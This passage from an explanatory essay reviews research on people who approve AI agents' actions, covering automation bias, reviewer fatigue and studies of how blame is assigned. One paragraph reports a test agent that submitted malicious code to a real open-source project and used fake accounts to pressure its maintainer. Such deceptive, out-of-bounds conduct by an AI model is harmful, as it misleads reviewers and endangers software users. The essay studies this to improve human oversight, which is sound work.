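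The amount of work it takes to disagree also matters. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, asked 2,784 people to check figures for greenhouse gas emissions that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports. Some participants only had to flag a wrong figure, while others also had to supply the right one. Those with the extra work made fewer corrections and accepted more errors. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, so a company that picks enthusiasts to supervise its agents may catch fewer of the agents' errors.

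Approvers may not realise they are missing anything. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, contained a defect that caused a visible failure, or contained a defect that passed all the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures. They often missed the other defects while remaining highly confident, and some ran general checks that could never have exposed the problem. Mara's feeling that she is being careful is therefore weak evidence that she is.

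### How approvers change over time

These experiments are all short, but an approver may do the job for years. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) analyzed 11,429 reviews of software changes written by AI agents, made over seven months by 400 repeat reviewers. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Reviewers left 22% fewer comments on the code in their latest reviews than in their earliest.

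Reviewers may have approved more because the agents got better, which would be sensible. Yu and colleagues can't rule this out, because they didn't measure the code's quality directly. But they found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the date did, which one wouldn't expect if better agents were the whole explanation. The reviewers who became more approving also had the largest drop in comments. That fits growing inattention, although reviewers also have less to comment on when the code is good.

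People who review an agent's code carefully may still approve its actions carelessly. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Developers who knew about security incidents did this more often than those who didn't, so warning people about what can go wrong may not be enough to make them check more closely.

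Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that supervising agents wears down the skills that supervision requires. They build on Lisanne Bainbridge's "irony of automation" from 1983, that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to take over when it fails. Their argument goes roughly like this:

1. Someone who supervises an agent does less of the underlying work, so she gets less practice at it.
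2. As her skills and attention fade, she relies on shortcuts, such as trusting a fluent explanation or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes.
3. Developers may treat her approvals as a sign that the agent did well and use them to train it.
4. Training then favours agents whose requests are easy to approve, for example because they come with confident summaries, and this weakens her judgement further.

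Evidence from other kinds of automation and some early studies of AI supports the first two steps. The last two describe a possibility that Mitchell and colleagues call a potential feedback loop. To test it, researchers would need to follow both the supervisors' skills and the agents' training.

Mitchell and colleagues reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they learned not to trust every search result. They argue that people using a search engine only have to evaluate results, whereas people supervising an agent have to authorise actions in the middle of a plan they must keep track of. They add that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. They partly agree with another objection, that better explanations and logs will solve the problem, but point out that a tired person can misuse a good explanation and that no interface can make up for a shift that is too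 long.

If they are right, Mara could lose control of her queue even if her job stayed the same. Suppose she was a good database administrator when she started, but after three years of writing almost no code, she fails to recognise a deletion that she would once have spotted. She could have practised in her own time, but her employer could have set aside an afternoon a month for ordinary database work, and it had more reason to know that her skills would fade. Tracing would therefore place most of the responsibility on the employer.

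### People who catch the errors

Some studies have had much more favourable results. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, a 2026 trial of AI in lung pathology, had doctors read cases with and without an AI system. The system was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The trial found that adopting the system's error made the doctor less accurate in only 12 of those readings. The doctors didn't necessarily catch the other 108 errors, since they might have got some of those cases wrong on their own. The advice in the mammogram experiment was wrong far more often than in this trial, and the researchers had designed it to mislead.

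Part of the difference may come from who the participants were. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared nine studies that found automation bias with four that didn't. Five of the nine used online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence for bias was much weaker or absent when experts did something close to their real work. Anthropic's 13.6% may therefore not apply to every approver, although its testers were at least professionals.

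Training may also help. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at the US military academy at West Point to identify military targets, then gave them advice from an algorithm or a human analyst and let them change their answers. The cadets showed less automation bias than a comparable group of the public. This doesn't prove that military training made the difference, and the 12-minute survey was much easier than working a shift.

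A second opinion from outside the system can also reduce the bias. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a randomised trial with 72 physicians in which three of a chatbot's six recommendations contained serious errors. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the chatbot's general accuracy and, for each case, a coloured light based on ratings from three other AI models. Physicians who saw the lights scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who didn't, with an uncertainty range of 1.4 to 13.9 points.

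The most striking success in stopping an agent was unplanned. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing AI agents' hacking abilities when one of them submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), the human maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026) reports that a student with no formal role in the review warned the maintainer that the code was malicious. When two accounts argued back, the student began to doubt his conclusion, not realising that an agent controlled both. He then tested the code safely on his own system, with help from an AI model, and confirmed that it was malicious.

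This shows that human review can stop even an agent that is trying to deceive the reviewers. But one success can't show how often review works, and AISI warned that in several cases the margin was narrow and depended on human vigilance. The circumstances were also unlike Mara's. The student could take as long as he liked and could check the code without relying on what the agent told him. The maintainer could refuse without asking anyone, and the code stayed out until he agreed. If Mara doubts a request, she has only the agent's description, the code and the rest of her 24 seconds.

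### Real and nominal approval

Between them, the student and the maintainer had time, independent information and the authority to refuse. An approver who lacks any one of these may have little control over a request. The evidence for each is uneven.

Giving approvers independent information has the best evidence behind it, because both Hossain's screens and the coloured lights improved people's decisions. The information has to come from somewhere other than the agent, since an agent that has misunderstood its task will repeat the misunderstanding in a longer explanation.

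The evidence that time matters is less direct, since none of these experiments varied only the time limit. But people took longer when they had more to read, and checking something independently always takes time.

Authority to refuse is not enough to give someone control. Anthropic's testers could refuse with one click and rarely did. The experiment on emissions figures suggests that what happens after a refusal also matters. If Mara has to write a report each time she rejects a request, she has the same formal power but will probably use it less. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage scrutiny and barring people from giving approvals they benefit from. The first recommendation would rule out Mara's bonus for clearing requests quickly.

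These conditions can hold for one request and not for the next. Even in a badly designed job, Mara has real control when a request plainly names the patient records, but only nominal control when it shows an obscure line of code. Her control may also shrink during the day as her attention fades. A general answer about whether approvers have control therefore can't settle who is to blame for the clinic's loss.

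A better study would follow people who approve agents' actions for a living. It could include 160 of them, each working 100 shifts, in eight groups of 20. The groups would cover every combination of three conditions: whether approvers have 24 seconds or two minutes per request, whether they see the agent's own description or an independent record of effects, and whether refusing a request has a downside for them. The researchers would plant one harmful request in every thousand, with safeguards so that it could never run. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting errors to test supervisors, but warn that this is also workplace surveillance, so participants would have to agree to it. Over the study, each approver with 24 seconds per request would see about 120 planted requests, and each with two minutes would see about 24. The researchers would also count refusals of harmless requests and test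 everyone's database skills at the start and end.

If the catch rate rose from 14% to 80% when people had all three advantages, approvers could have real control, and companies that withhold it would bear a lot of responsibility for doing so. If the rate stayed below 20% in every group, approving single actions would be a poor safeguard however well the job was designed, and companies would need to rely on automated checks and rules set in advance.

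Even these results would only describe groups. To learn whether a particular approver could have caught a request she missed, the researchers could show it to her again the next morning, by itself and with ten minutes to review it. If it still seemed harmless to her, she probably couldn't have recognised the problem at the time. If she saw the problem at once, the researchers could then check how many of her colleagues in the same group had missed it. If nearly all of them had, the fault would lie mostly in the job. If nearly all of them had caught it, she would need to explain why she hadn't.

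## Whom people blame, and how responsible supervisors feel

Suppose a researcher asks the clinic's patients how much Mara is to blame for the lost records, and their answers average 70 out of 100. Mara gives herself 30. Neither number measures how much blame she deserves. The patients may not know that she had 24 seconds, and she may not want to remember that she was hurrying.

A supervisor's responsibility depends on what she knew and could have done, not on how much observers blame her or how responsible she feels. Observers' blame is evidence of her responsibility only if they know the relevant facts and base their blame on them. Experimenters can test which facts affect blame by changing one at a time. If people blame a supervisor less when she has less time, they are responding to how much control she has. Her own account is also evidence, because she knows what she noticed and how hard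 she tried, but she has a motive to excuse herself and can't report a danger she never saw.

People's judgements about whom to blame, and supervisors' judgements about their own responsibility, have effects even when they are wrong. A juror's blame can end a supervisor's career, and a supervisor who feels responsible may check the agent's work more carefully.

### Blame for the person nearest the decision

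In two online experiments described in *In the loop, out of sync* (2026), 780 people read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency. It wrongly gave one patient a low priority, and the patient died. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, a nurse who worked with it, the IT staff who designed it and the hospital board that commissioned it.

The first experiment varied whether the nurse approved each decision, watched and could step in, or had no part once the system was running. Participants held her far less responsible when she had no part. It made almost no difference whether she approved decisions or watched, although lawyers and philosophers pay a lot of attention to that distinction.

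The second experiment also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking and tracing conditions for meaningful human control. On their account, a system that fails these conditions can leave the nurse without the kind of control that blame requires. When the system failed them, participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible, but their ratings of the nurse barely changed. They may have overlooked her excuse, or they may have thought that a nurse should notice a very sick patient whatever a computer says, and the ratings can't distinguish between these explanations. The results only partly fit the idea of a moral crumple zone, because participants held the nurse about as responsible as before but also assigned more responsibility to the people behind the system.

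People can also blame a human more simply because an override exists. ACSH's *The Illusion of Control* describes a study in which 97 Americans considered cars, surgical robots and other automated systems. When a system had a manual mode, they shifted blame from the AI to the human. This is reasonable if the person had time to use the manual mode. Mara's reject button is also an override, and people who hear about the button but not about the 24 seconds will probably overestimate her control.

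### Why the experiments disagree about people and machines

In some experiments, people blame the human more than the machine, and in others they blame the machine more. Much of the disagreement seems to come from differences in the stories participants read.

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) told about 160 participants that an AI system had hacked into bank accounts to make money. They varied who had chosen the goal and who had chosen the method, and asked participants to rate blame from 0 to 100.

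| Who made the choices | Blame for the user | Blame for the AI |
|---|---|---|
| The user chose the goal and the hacking | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| The user chose the goal and the AI chose the hacking | 49.7 | 73.7 |
| The AI chose both | 49.4 | 73.2 |

The AI acted last in every version, so the order of events can't explain the change. People mostly blamed whoever had chosen the hacking. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made almost no difference, although an AI that chooses its own goal is much more autonomous. Mara's case falls between the first two rows, because the agent chose the deletion and she agreed to it.

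In a further experiment, Carro and Lagnado swapped the roles, so that an AI gave the instruction and a person did the hacking. Participants judged the person to be more of a cause than an AI that had done the same thing. When the story mentioned the AI's developer, participants saw the user as less of a cause, but they did not see the AI as less of one.

In *Who's to Blame?*, Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025) studied people and machines that act independently and both contribute to a harm, whereas Carro and Lagnado's user and AI depended on each other. Across three studies, 628 people read stories about driving, medicine and military decisions in which each party either followed or broke the relevant norms. In the first two studies, participants blamed those who broke a norm more than those who didn't, and this difference was the same for humans and machines. In the third, the more they blamed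 one party, the less they blamed the other.

The first result suggests that people react to something relevant, since breaking a norm often makes someone negligent. The third is harder to defend, because participants seem to have divided moral blame as if there were a fixed amount of it, and there isn't. If the clinic's patients do the same, they will blame Mara less whenever they blame the company or the agent more, even though her own conduct is unchanged.

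When a story doesn't make clear who was at fault, people may rely more on assumptions about who was in charge. In the four studies of *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams*, about 1,800 people considered a two-member team that processed bank loans and made a mistake, such as discriminating against applicants. The story didn't indicate which member had caused it. In the last study, people judging someone else gave the human 64 points out of 100 for responsibility if her partner was an AI and 55 if her partner was another human. People who imagined themselves in her place could easily have blamed the AI, but they gave themselves 56 points with an AI partner and 45 with a human one.

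Similarly, people blamed the human more than the automated driver for accidents in which the two shared a car and both made mistakes, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars*. Almost 5,000 people judged these accidents. Other driving experiments found the opposite. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) notes that Franklin and colleagues found greater blame for automated drivers in every situation they tested, and that who gets more blame depends on what researchers compare.

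Results may also depend on whom participants are allowed to blame. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* compares how mock jurors divide fault before and after the AI is removed as an option. This matters because courts generally can't make an AI system pay. Suppose jurors give the agent 40% of the fault for the clinic's loss, the company 40% and Mara 20%. If they then have to reassign the agent's share, Mara's share can rise even though her conduct hasn't changed. It rises to 33% if they divide the agent's 40% between her and the company in proportion to their existing shares, and to 60% if they give it all to her as the nearest human.

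Most of these experiments use invented stories, but in *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), participants judged real decision-makers and could pay to punish them. Some of the decision-makers had received advice from an AI or a person. When decision-makers followed selfish advice, slightly less responsibility shifted to an AI adviser than to a human one (35.7 against 37.8 points). Following an AI's advice therefore seems to excuse people nearly as much as following a person's.

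### Doctors who follow or override an AI

Malpractice experiments are closer to Mara's situation, because a doctor decides after seeing what an AI recommends. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one case, a radiologist had missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain.

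| What the jurors heard | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleeding too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleeding | Nearly 75% |

The radiologist made the same mistake each time. It makes some sense to judge him more harshly if the AI had found the bleeding, because the warning brought him closer to meeting the knowledge condition. But a radiologist who gets 50 false alarms a day has less reason to trust the next one, and a juror who doesn't know about them will overestimate what the radiologist knew. Michael Bernstein, who led the research, thinks people often assume that AI is always right.

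The order of work also affects blame. In a 2026 experiment by some of the same researchers, described in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist still saw no bleeding. Each of 282 mock jurors read one of two versions of the case. Nearly 75% found that the radiologist had failed in his duty to the patient when he had looked only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when he had also examined the scan before seeing the AI's result. A second reading is evidence of care, so the jurors had a reason to be more lenient, but a hospital could add a hasty first reading just to look better in court.

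In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) suggest that whether overriding an AI is risky depends on what it advised. They told 2,808 people, including 248 German doctors, about a cancer patient harmed by a drug dose. The hospital's AI had recommended either the standard dose or an unusual one, and her doctor had accepted or rejected the recommendation. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a seven-point scale.

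American participants rated accepting standard advice as more reasonable (5.45) than rejecting it (4.74). For unusual advice, the ratings were 5.16 for accepting and 5.03 for rejecting, which Tacconelli and colleagues treated as equivalent. The German doctors also saw accepting standard advice as more reasonable than rejecting it, but made little distinction when the advice was unusual.

These results are compatible with the radiologist results. The radiologist ignored a warning that turned out to be right, and the cancer doctor viewed least favorably departed from both standard care and the AI's advice. Someone who overrides an AI to follow normal practice doesn't seem to be judged as harshly. If Mara had rejected an unusual deletion and the delay had caused a problem, jurors might have been fairly forgiving, but her employer might not be if it counts every rejection against her.

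### An experiment with drone overseers

Much of the research on how responsible supervisors feel uses tasks that participants carry out themselves. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had 274 people oversee a simulated autonomous delivery drone. Each person watched ten 40-second videos of flights. After 30 seconds, a problem such as bad weather arose, and a sound signalled that the participant had to take over. When the video ended, six possible actions appeared, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose one or reject them all.

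A simulated AI system helped by greying out actions that it classed as unsafe. It left six, four, two or one available, depending on the group. In the first nine flights, the available actions always included the right one. In the tenth, every action led to a crash, so that every participant would experience at least one crash. Participants then rated their agreement with statements such as "I was responsible for the crash of the drone" on a seven-point scale.

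People with only one available action felt less responsible than everyone else. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about it. People with two actions did not feel significantly more or less responsible than those with six. People with one action made better and faster decisions, as expected, since the AI had left them only the right one. Those with two did no better than those with six. Participants could always reject every action, but they did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting them couldn't save the drone.

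Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options without making people feel less responsible, as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn that a company might exploit this by offering a choice that is only for show.

The tenth flight suggests that the warning is justified. Nobody could have prevented that crash, but participants with six actions still felt more responsible for it than participants with one, presumably because they had chosen. Another possible explanation is that people with more options had crashed more often in earlier flights and were thinking of those crashes too. But if the appearance of choice is enough to make people feel responsible, Mara could feel responsible for an obscure deletion just because her screen has two buttons.

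Participants also held the AI about as responsible as its developer. Faas and colleagues infer that people treated the AI as a moral agent, and they worry that an overseer who sees it that way may assume its recommendations already take morality into account. The worry is sensible, but the evidence that people saw the AI as a moral agent is thin. Participants rated whether "the system" was responsible for the crash, and someone could agree while meaning only that the system caused it, as ice causes a skid. According to Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?*, people in another study gave AI assistants part of the responsibility even when they saw them purely as tools. But they gave none to an instrument without AI, so they probably meant more than that the assistant was a cause.

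### Feelings during the task and judgements afterwards

Other experiments have less consistent results, partly because they measure different things. Didion, Garaialde and Coyle (2026), in *Judgement and the Feeling of Agency When Instructing a Computer to Act*, distinguish an immediate feeling of having done something from a later judgement about it. They measured the feeling by asking people to estimate the time between two events, because people who cause something deliberately tend to perceive their action and its result as closer together in time than they really were.

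In a study by Didion and colleagues, participants gave a computer an instruction, the computer acted on it, and a result followed. Participants immediately felt that they had caused the computer's first action, but not the final result. When asked later, however, they judged that they had caused the result if it was meaningful and their instruction had been specific. So Mara might not feel that she deleted the records when they vanish, yet conclude that evening that she did. Didion and colleagues recommend designing systems that make people stop and reflect, because the immediate feeling is unreliable.

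Soldiers' sense of agency can also change separately from how responsible they judge themselves to be. In *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), military cadets played drone operators deciding whether to launch attacks that risked collateral damage. They worked without AI, with an aggressive AI or with a cautious one. Their immediate sense of agency was stronger in morally difficult situations, but they reported less responsibility when either AI was involved. The AI's recommendations also influenced their decisions in difficult cases.

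The cadets reported less responsibility with an AI, while people in the imagined loan teams took more, probably because the studies compared the AI with different alternatives. The cadets would otherwise have decided without any support, so the AI gave them something to share the decision with. People in the loan teams would otherwise have had a human colleague, who is easier to share responsibility with than a machine. Kirchkamp and Strobel (2019) also compared human and machine partners, but had people actually divide money, and found no difference in responsibility or guilt. People may be more willing to accept responsibility for a mistake they imagine than for a decision they actually make.

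### Low felt responsibility as an accurate report

A supervisor who feels little responsibility may simply be right that she has little control. To test this, researchers need to measure what she contributes. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, did so with people who had to spot defective items with help from an automatic classifier. They define a person's share of responsibility as

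H(X|Y) / H(X)

where X is the person's choice, Y is the machine's classification and H measures uncertainty in bits. The formula gives the proportion of the uncertainty about her choice that remains once we know what the machine indicated. If she always copies the machine, nothing remains and her share is zero. If she ignores it, her share is 100%.

Suppose the machine marks half the items as defective and she follows it nine times out of ten. Before we know the machine's answer, her choice has 1 bit of uncertainty, the same as a coin toss. Once we know the answer, 0.47 bits remain, so her share is 47%. If she follows it 99 times out of 100, her share is 8%.

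How responsible people felt was quite well matched to how much they contributed. Among the less accurate participants, felt responsibility averaged 4.3 with a poor classifier and 2.5 with a good one. Among the more accurate, it averaged 4.9 and 3.9. This supports the view that people who feel little responsibility are judging their role accurately. But actual contributions explained only about a third of the effect that participants' own ability and the classifier's had on how responsible they felt. Their opinion of the classifier had more influence, so someone who overrates her system may feel less responsible than she should.

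The formula also measures contribution rather than blame. It gives a zero both to a person who copies the machine because she can't tell good items from bad and to one who could tell but isn't paying attention, though only the second is at fault.

Users and observers misjudge responsibility in different ways. In Douer and Meyer (2022), *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, one member of each pair did a task with an automated system while the other watched. The users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits. The observers gave too little weight to the system's abilities when they judged the user's share of responsibility. If the same happens at the clinic, Mara's 30 is too low and the patients' 70 is too high.

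### Low felt responsibility as a bias

People may also feel less responsible than they are and take less care as a result. In *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI*, Tontrup and Sprigman gave people $10 to divide with someone else. Those who involved an AI in the decision gave away less, and people who saw the AI as more responsible were more likely to use it. Participants had complete control over whether to be generous, but some seem to have used the AI as an excuse.

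The evidence from driving is less clear. Titah (2024), in *How AI Skews Our Sense of Responsibility* in MIT Sloan Management Review, describes two studies of what makes drivers take back control from a self-driving car. In the first, the more people trusted the car, the less likely they were to stay aware enough of the road to take over. Participants generally said they accepted responsibility, but their sense of agency had no significant effect on whether they intended to take over if something went wrong. Titah expects many users to feel encouraged to avoid the responsibility to intervene.

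That goes a little beyond the results, since these drivers did accept responsibility. The study shows that accepting it doesn't guarantee that a driver will pay attention. It also gives a reason to doubt that feeling more in control would be enough to make supervisors step in, although what people do in a car may differ from what they intend to do.

To test whether a low sense of responsibility accurately reflects low control or is a bias, researchers would have to change how responsible people feel without changing their control. They could give 200 approvers the same requests, the same time and the same reject button, and tell half of them that they will have to explain some of their decisions to the people affected. Suppose this group feels more responsible and catches 40% of harmful requests, while the other group catches 15%. The second group could then have caught more, and its low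 sense of responsibility was probably part of the problem. If the first group feels more responsible but also catches 15%, a low sense of responsibility wasn't what limited the approvers, and making them feel more responsible would add guilt without helping them catch more harmful requests.

The researchers should also do the reverse and give some approvers a clear record of what each change will do. If their catch rate rises and they feel more responsible, the feeling depends on how much control they actually have. If a useless record increases the feeling just as much, it depends on how much control they appear to have, as it may have among the drone overseers.

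Both readings could be true of Mara on the same day. She can't judge the 60 obscure requests in her queue, so she is right to feel little control over them and little responsibility for them. But if that feeling spreads to the other 1,140, she may stop reading requests she could easily have understood, and feeling less responsible would be a poor excuse for missing them.
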